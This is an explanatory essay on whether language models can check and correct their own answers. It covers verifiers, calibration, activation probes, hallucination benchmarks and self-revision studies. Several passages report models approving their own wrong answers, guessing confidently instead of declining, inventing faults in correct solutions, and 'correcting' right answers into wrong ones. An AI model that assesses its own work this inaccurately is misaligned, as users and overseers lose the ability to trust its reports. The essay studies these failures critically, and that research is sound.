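*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that the advantage of checking depends on how many right answers a question has. If it has only one, anyone who can find that answer can also check a proposed one by comparing the two. When there are many, a generator can pick an easy one, as the learner did by sticking to positive numbers, but a verifier has to judge whatever answer it receives.

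A test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how little computation a check can take. It checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of their product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose somebody claims that the product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so the last entry is wrong.

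Instead of repeating the multiplication, Freivalds' test tosses a coin for each column to get a random list *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by *r*. If C really is the product, the two must match. With *r* = (1, 1), B gives (11, 15), and A turns that into (41, 93). C gives (41, 94), so C is wrong. There are four possible choices of *r*:

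| *r* | A times (B times *r*) | C times *r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test catches this error at least half the time. Suppose C differs from the true product in some column. If the other coin tosses are held fixed, changing that column's toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results. The difference can't be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one of them exposes the error.

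Repeating the test with fresh coin tosses halves the risk of accepting a wrong product each time. After twenty rounds, a wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing, and a correct product always passes. The test saves no work on a matrix this small, but for matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while each round of the test takes about three million.

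This is a much better verifier than the ones that approve or reject a language model's answers. Its false acceptance rate is proved rather than estimated from labelled cases, and it holds no matter who produced the answer, as long as the coins are tossed afterwards. It also has no blind spot, because every wrong product fails for at least half of the possible choices of *r*. The tosses are independent, so further rounds keep lowering the false acceptance rate.

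### What the checker has to go on

The results on checking and the results on learning don't conflict, because they concern different obstacles. With fifty numbers and a total, or two matrices and their supposed product, the problem defines a right answer, and a program can check whether a given answer is right. The only obstacle is the amount of computation, and checking an answer often takes less than searching for one.

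Gold's learner has unlimited computation, and the detector in the work of Karbasi and colleagues can even test any statement against any candidate for the truth without computational effort. But the detector doesn't know which candidate is the truth, and true examples may never be enough to identify it. A check that takes little computation needs a criterion that the checker can compute, and a learner with only true examples may not have one. Labels for false statements only partly make up for this, since they expose errors one at a time and never show that none are left.

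Whether a model can check its answer to a question can depend on what information it has. A model that has never seen a person's date of birth can't verify it, however long it reasons, but it can quickly look the date up if given the register of births.

Language models face both kinds of question, so we can't infer from either set of results how well a particular model will check its own work. A model may also fail to apply a criterion it has, as when small models approved 5 + 8 = 16 even though they could do the sum.

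## Do language models carry an internal signal of their own errors?

If larger models also miss errors that they have the means to catch, as the small models did with 5 + 8 = 16, a better method of reading the model might find them. Researchers have looked for signs of error in four places:

- the confidence a model states when someone asks how sure it is
- the probability it gives to its answer
- the agreement among several answers to the same question
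- its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text

### Confidence and probability

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 48 of them right, and is 60% confident in another 40 and gets 24 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the weighted average is 6 points, or 0.06.

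A calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If Alice got 95 out of 100 questions right and said she was 95% sure of each answer, she would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use her confidence to find the five mistakes. Researchers measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Alice's AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing at random. If Ben marked all his wrong answers and none of his right ones, his AUROC would be 1.

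In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". Large models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated when the question had a suitable format, and the models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several other answers they had produced.

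Averaging the probabilities of the words in an answer is simpler, but the average depends on phrasing as well as truth. A correct answer may get a low probability because it could be worded in many ways, while a familiar falsehood may get a high one. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, tried this average on trivia answers from four models and got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.79.

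The accuracy of a model's verdicts on its own answers can overstate its ability to detect errors. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, so the researchers could check which facts the models had seen. The largest model's verdicts on its own answers were right 84% and 80% of the time on two sets of facts from its training data, but only 55% and 53% of the time on two sets of questions about later events. Its answers to the first two sets were right 83% and 80% of the time, so it would have done almost exactly as well there by approving every answer, although the researchers call it reliable on what it has seen.

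The smallest model had the opposite pattern. Its verdicts were right 28% and 34% of the time on facts from its training data and 61% and 66% on later events. Rejecting every answer would have scored 24%, 30%, 66% and 67%. So the contrast between seen and unseen facts probably says more about each model's habit of approving or rejecting than about its ability to sort. (The researchers had also kept only those later events that all the models failed to answer without multiple-choice options, so the questions were unusually hard.)

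### Asking several times

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks each sentence of an answer for support in the model's other answers. If a biography gives a different birthplace each time, the model has probably made the birthplace up.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures the disagreement. A language model first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" count as one answer. Suppose that out of ten answers, six mean Lyon, three mean Paris and one means Nice. The entropy is

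−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

It would be zero if all ten agreed, and about 3.3 bits if they were all different.

Neither method can catch an error that the model repeats every time. If a model has learned the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten answers of "Canberra". Comparing the samples is then like Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is for arbitrary errors, not for those a model has learned from mistaken text.

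Sampled answers can also differ without being wrong, as ten answers to "Name a prime number" might. Each extra sample takes about as much computation as the original answer, which matters when an answer includes pages of working.

### Reading the activations

For each token in a text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

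Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Such a model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and tries again, so its working may contain several provisional answers. They split the working into segments at these words, had another model mark each provisional answer as right or wrong against the true one, and trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of each segment.

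The probes worked quite well on new questions from the same dataset. The AUROC was over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, and 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Using the probe to stop a model as soon as it had probably reached the right answer cut its output by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. Without the probe, the model often kept working after it was right, so it was evidently making poor use of the information in its hidden states.

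Ghasemabadi and Niu's Gnosis estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct. It uses the last layer's hidden states for the whole question and answer, rather than a single hidden state, along with attention maps, which show which tokens the model drew on when processing each of the others. It compresses these inputs to a fixed size before making its estimate. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length.

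Across four models, Gnosis's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 on competition mathematics and between 0.83 and 0.89 on trivia. On the smallest model it reached 0.95 on mathematics, compared with 0.86 for a probe that read only one token's hidden state. Ghasemabadi and Niu slightly exaggerate when they report that Gnosis consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model that judged the answers by reading them. Gemini did better in three of the twelve comparisons, including 0.92 against 0.85 on mathematics answers from the largest model. Gnosis's performance is still remarkable for such a small program.

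These probes may be predicting errors more than detecting them. Gnosis does nearly as well with 40% of the output as with all of it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a probe was right 65% of the time when the model was a tenth of the way to a provisional answer, and 79% at best. A signal that exists before the answer can't come from checking the answer. It probably reflects, at least partly, how hard the question is for the model. A probe that detected only difficulty could still have a high AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard questions, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

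### Who marks the answers?

A probe learns which patterns in a model's activations go with correct answers by training on answers already marked right or wrong. Gnosis was trained on the model's answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, which a program marked by comparing them with an answer key. The keys came from outside the model, so the paper abstract's claim that the signals can be extracted "without external supervision" is true only in the sense that no person marked the answers by hand.

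Even if a language model's internal states carry information about its errors, training a probe to read that information requires some labelled errors. The signal is like the needle on an unmarked fuel gauge, which moves with the fuel level but can't be read until someone uses a dipstick to find where "full" and "empty" should go. Once the dial is marked, the dipstick is no longer needed. Training a probe can be cheap, and it cost about $25 for the largest model that Gnosis read. Detection also requires labelled errors in the theoretical setting of Karbasi and colleagues.

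One possible counterexample is a probe that Burns and colleagues trained in 2022 without labels. They gave a model pairs of contradictory statements, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no", and searched its activations for a feature that took opposite values for the two. Truth is such a feature, because exactly one statement in each pair is true, but other features that flip between the two statements would fit too. Falsehood fits equally well, so somebody still needs a known case to tell which value means true. The method therefore needs some outside information, though far less than an ordinary probe.

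### How far do probes carry over?

The labels used to train a probe are easiest to get for questions people can already answer. A probe would be most valuable on questions they can't, so it matters a great deal whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic). The numbers are AUROCs.

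| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on one of the two easier sets of mathematics problems also worked well on the other. Those trained on mathematics did badly on logic puzzles, where a score of 0.56 is barely better than chance, although even the probe trained on logic scored only 0.67. Oddly, the logic probe separated correct AIME answers from incorrect ones as well as any other probe.

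On new datasets, the probes' calibration worsened more than their ability to sort right answers from wrong ones. The probe trained on MATH had a calibration error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME, and the logic probe's error on AIME was 0.31. A probe moved to a new subject may therefore still be useful for ranking answers, but its percentages are unreliable. Similarly, in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, and found that the predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

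Gnosis, which was trained only on mathematics and trivia, scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on academic questions from many fields, lower than on the subjects it was trained on but clearly better than chance. Ye and colleagues report a more worrying result. Their simple probe on the largest OLMo 2 model scored 71% and 78% on facts from the training data, but about 51% on later events. We should expect this if activations show whether the model has a fact stored, since it had stored none of the later events.

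A probe trained on one model can also work on another. A version of Gnosis trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.93 on mathematics when applied to a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. Gnosis performs worse when the two models write in different styles, and the researchers don't claim that it works for unrelated models.

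### Planted errors and a model's own

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, could stop the model from verifying its answers. Countdown is an easy case because the model can compare its result with the target given in the question.

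Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the working of four reasoning models and let them continue. Three of the models, all based on DeepSeek-R1, rarely corrected the error in their working. Yet on GSM8K problems they gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the working had ended in a wrong answer. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in its working more often.

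The researchers still saw the silent corrections on new problems they had written themselves, which suggests that the models had not just memorised the answers to the well-known ones. The corrections also appeared when the researchers hid the question and left the model only the faulty working, so it is less likely that the models were ignoring the working and solving the problem afresh.

But the models almost never did this with their own mistakes. Without planted errors, the smallest DeepSeek model had the highest rate, on GSM8K. It reached a right answer from wrong working in 1.9% of all its runs, or about one in nine of the runs with wrong working. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because planted errors fall on both easy and hard problems, while a model's own errors are mostly on problems it finds hard. Still, a shared error would produce this difference. A model that would have written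 3 + 4 = 7 can notice that a planted 6 is wrong, but whatever led it to make its own mistake is likely to make that mistake look right.

Phan and colleagues also subtracted the average activations in runs with correct working from the average in runs with a silent correction. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it about 5 percentage points better on one benchmark at finding errors in solutions it was given, and subtracting it made the model worse. The difference therefore affects how the model checks. But adding it brought at most two more correct answers on each year's 30 AIME problems, and it sometimes led a model to find fault with correct solutions. The researchers had to know the right answers to choose which runs to compare, so their method depends on an answer key too.

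### Noticing a planted thought

Some experiments suggest that models can report on their activations without a probe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models that he might inject a "thought" into them and asked whether they noticed one. To inject a thought about capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations on text in capitals, subtracted its activations on ordinary text, and added the difference to its activations during the conversation.

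With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the company's production models reported one. By the rule of three, the rate of false reports is probably below about 3%. A report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there was none. If half of all trials include an injection and there are no false reports, a model that reports nothing still has a 44% chance of having received one. Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) also found no false reports when they repeated the experiment on open models. Models that had only been pretrained lacked the ability, which appeared during later training.

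A model could notice an injected thought without knowing when its own answers are wrong. It may be able to detect the injection because it disturbs the model's normal processing, whereas a false belief learned from training text is part of that processing. Even if the model accurately reported that it was thinking of Sydney, the report wouldn't show whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point, the model replied that the word was intentional. It was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state. That is a sensible test of intention, but a model that sincerely gets something wrong would also pass it.

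### How often do models guess?

If a model can use some signal of its own ignorance, it should decline to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, runs the test on new models. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

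In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy, at 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions. A year later the leading models differed enormously. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Claude Fable 5.1's other published scores imply a rate of about 70%. (The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.)

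A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows its own limits and has to be read together with accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. About 76% of its full answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly but was wrong on fewer than 5%, so about 93% of its full answers were correct. As with Alice and Ben, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

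The rate also does not distinguish blind guesses from firmly held mistakes. Training could teach a model to decline to answer when it would otherwise guess, but a model that consistently answers "Sydney" may have no internal signal that the answer is wrong.

The best evidence here that models can act on such a signal comes from a comparison of two OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Declining more questions at random would have removed correct answers as well as wrong ones, so Astra either declined mainly questions it would have got wrong or had enough additional knowledge to make up for the correct answers it withheld.

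## What happens when a model reviews and revises its own answers?

Most users can't read a model's activations, which may contain some signal of its errors. Instead, they ask the model to review its answer, say what is wrong with it and write a better one, sometimes several times. For this to help, the model must notice errors, locate them, fix them and leave correct answers alone. A model can be good at some of these and bad at others, and its final score doesn't show which.

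### The dispute of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, then give feedback on it and revise it for up to four rounds. In one example, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, commented that this was slow, and replaced the repeated addition with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Most of the tasks, such as writing an engaging reply in a conversation, had no single right answer.

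On school mathematics, self-revision never raised scores by more than 0.2 points. In its feedback, ChatGPT approved 94% of its answers, although only 75% were right. Even if it approved every right answer, it must also have approved about three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model retry whole tasks. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong and kept it for the next attempt. Scores rose by 22 points on household tasks in a text game, 20 on questions about Wikipedia articles and up to 11 on programming. But the method needed a way to detect failure. In the text game, a simple rule could do this, for example by checking whether the model kept repeating an action. In programming, the model wrote its own tests and a computer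 ran them. On the Wikipedia questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one.

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without an answer key. When they used the key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice common-sense questions rose from 76% to 90%, and GPT-4's on school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38% after one round of review, and GPT-4 fell to 89% after two. The key protects right answers because the model never revises them. On multiple-choice questions, each request to try again also rules out an option.

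Huang and colleagues also found that some comparisons unfairly favoured revision. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. ChatGPT covered 44% of the words at first and 67% after revision. When Huang and colleagues put the word "ALL" in the first prompt, a version of the same model covered 82% before revision and 75% after it. Reviewing also takes extra computation, which could be used for more attempts instead. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to mathematics problems, producing nine responses in total, they scored 83%, compared with 88% for a majority vote over nine separate answers.

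Some of the drop in scores came from the wording of the request. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answers to mathematics questions, which assumes that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on mathematics when they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Human annotators marked the solutions for four of the tasks and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, picked the right step (or correctly reported that there was no mistake) only 53% of the time.

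The researchers then used the marked locations to help PaLM 2 repair its own working. The model discarded the wrong step and everything after it, wrote a different step and continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. So the model could often repair a mistake that it would have struggled to find. However, some of this benefit comes from knowing that there is a mistake, because a marked location reveals that too.

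In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave models their own guesses about where their errors were. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its errors without a guessed location and 15% with one, while Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29% to 13%. A wrong location may well be worse than none, since it leads the model to rewrite a part that was correct.

Li's main claim is that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because the few errors they make are "deeper", such as misreading the problem. This is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. The strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, made only 30 errors and corrected 5. If it had corrected 8, it would have matched GPT-3.5's correction rate. Li also writes that guessed error locations hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 errors with them, up from 5 without.

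In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet they corrected similar shares. Li gave the models only wrong answers to review, so the 82% may mostly reflect a tendency of GPT-3.5 to label answers wrong, whether or not they are.

### Leaving correct answers alone

Tyen and colleagues' repair method also broke some right answers, all of which had a faulty step in their working. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, it fixed 44% of the wrong answers and broke about 7% of the right ones, which was three out of only 45. They calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

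Zhang gives the general formula. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones. If it starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it repairs 120 and breaks 30, a net gain of 90. If it starts with 900, it repairs 30 and breaks 45, a net loss of 15. Revision improves accuracy if the initial accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *h*) and reduces it if the initial accuracy is higher, where *r* is the fraction of wrong answers repaired and *h* is the fraction of right answers broken. In this example, the threshold is about 86%.

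The table applies this to real models. Zhang measured the Llama and OLMo models, and Stav and colleagues measured the others. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. SAT gives the model a logical formula and asks for true and false values that satisfy it. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions. The table uses multiple-choice versions of both. All figures are percentages of all questions, except the break-even accuracy, which comes from the break-even formula.

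| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Right after revision | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 28.9 | 3.3 | 43.0 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 88.2 | 87 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 87.6 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 | 34 |
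| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 | 88 |

The two Llama models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger one only 5%. The smaller one still gained 25 points while the larger one lost 1, because only 17% of the smaller model's first answers were right. That score is suspiciously low for school word problems, on which the older Llama 2 70B scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Zhang's setup probably hindered the first answer, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt at the problem.

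Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of whether a causal claim follows from some correlations. Zhang also tried five ways of asking 11 of the models to reconsider their BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Pressing the models to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

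One remedy is to revise only when revision is likely to help. Zhang trained small programs to decide this from the first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 81% without revision, 72% when revising every time and 86% with the program. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal questions, revising every time raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but the program left it at 56%. These results are provisional because Zhang could not confirm in every case that the test questions were separate from those used to build the program. The method also needs labelled answers for training.

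Stav and colleagues report more favourable results for revision, mainly because they chose tasks that should suit it. On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. We should expect this when the question itself supplies a criterion for checking the answer. Without such a criterion, a model can revise for no good reason. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell. The researchers did not compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so voting might achieve some of the gains with less compute.

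### Repeated review

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their reasoning in marked steps. When an answer was wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step, went back to the step before and continued from there. The researchers tested eight open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

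When an answer key decided which answers to revise, the method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20% to 40%, though part of the gain came from writing in marked steps. The models went back far enough to remove the first error in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when the steps weren't marked. These figures include cases where a model went back further than necessary, and they rely on three stronger models' judgment of where the first error was. Restarting before the first error was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it. So these models were better at locating mistakes than Tyen and colleagues' results would suggest, at least once they knew there was a mistake.

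The gains disappeared when the models had to judge their own answers. They changed 10.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 6.2% of their wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than 36% of the original answers are right. Taking nine verdicts on each answer, and revising only if all nine were negative, cut the share of right answers broken to 6.0%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers fixed to 3.5%. This barely changed the break-even accuracy, which rose to 37%.

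The models also called a growing share of their correct answers wrong in later rounds. This could happen even if their judgement stayed the same, because a correct answer leaves the loop as soon as the model recognises it. Later rounds therefore contain a larger share of the questions on which the model fails to recognise a correct answer. The opposite happens in a chain of checks on accepted answers, where later checks see mostly the errors that earlier ones missed.

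When a model approved an answer, the loop had done more good than harm. The harm was concentrated in cases where the model ran out of rounds, or judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a mistake. Revision made 77% of the initially correct answers wrong in the first case and 51% in the second. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the model's first answer in both cases, and revision then usually produced a small net gain. The rule is sensible, but they adopted it after seeing where the harm occurred, apparently on the same problems.

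Kim's *SIEVE* found no such gain from simple self-checks. Six Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, checked their own answers to school mathematics problems, and none improved. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 15.5 points; the other losses were smaller, and some were within the margin of error. Some Gemma models seemed to improve on programming tasks, but that could have been chance. A more capable outside model was also an unreliable judge, accepting up to 89.5% of one model's wrong answers.

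### Letting a program judge

If a model's verdicts are the weak point, we can see what the rest of the loop is worth by replacing them with verdicts that are always right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, did this with an OpenAI model from 2023, GPT-4-0613, and 100 examples of each of four puzzles:

- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 1, 1, 4 and 6, for instance, 1 × 1 × 4 × 6 works.
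- In graph colouring, the player colours a set of points, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and conditions replaced by unrelated words.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it tried again with the full history of attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In the other conditions, a program checked the solution against the puzzle's rules. Such a program is a sound verifier, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer to the question it was set. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

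| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Program says only right or wrong | Program also names the first error | Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique helped only on Blocksworld. In a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts, the model accepted 84% of correct Blocksworld plans and 19% of wrong ones. On graph colouring it accepted 4% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, evidence that a solution was wrong. When criticising colourings, it often cited connections that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

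The program's verdict improved results on every puzzle, and on three of the four, more detailed feedback added almost nothing. In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the original question again until the program accepted a solution. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this did about as well as giving feedback. With 25 attempts, it did better than feedback on every puzzle except Blocksworld, and each attempt used fewer tokens because the prompt didn't keep growing. Without the program, extra attempts helped little. Choosing the most common of 15 answers scored within two points of a single answer on all four puzzles.

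Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mostly from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This is right for three of the puzzles, but they go too far in reporting very little difference between levels of feedback. On Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. GPT-4 could evidently use accurate, specific criticism when the puzzle was not too hard for it.

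GPT-4-0613 is now very old, and its scores are almost no evidence of how current models would do on these puzzles. The sound verifier's advantage depends less on the model. It never accepts a wrong solution, and if it also accepts every correct one, as these programs did, the loop can't lose a right answer, whichever model proposes it.

### The same error from someone else

A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because the error is in its own reply. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model has to continue a reply that already gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but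 not in its own reply, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as the proportional drop in right answers. If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 28% of the time when it was the model's, the blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models, none of them trained for long reasoning, was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones like 1 + 1 = 3 to mistakes in competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

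Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui's explanation is that models' training data rarely contains corrections. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example has no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Tsui also examined two large sets of text written by reasoning models, where the typical example has 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

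The experiment shows that models sometimes fail to use what they know, but its design limits what else we can conclude, mainly because the model did not make the planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. So models miss most of their real errors regardless of whom the errors are attributed to, as we would expect of shared errors.

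The two versions differ in the apparent source of the error and also in whether the model has to reopen an answer that looks finished or starts a new reply. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. A request for review also starts a new reply, so the blind spot is probably more of a problem for unprompted correction than for the review loops in the other experiments. Every question in the benchmark came with an error, so the 89% figure doesn't measure whether "Wait" also leads models to change right answers.

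### Do the results apply to current models?

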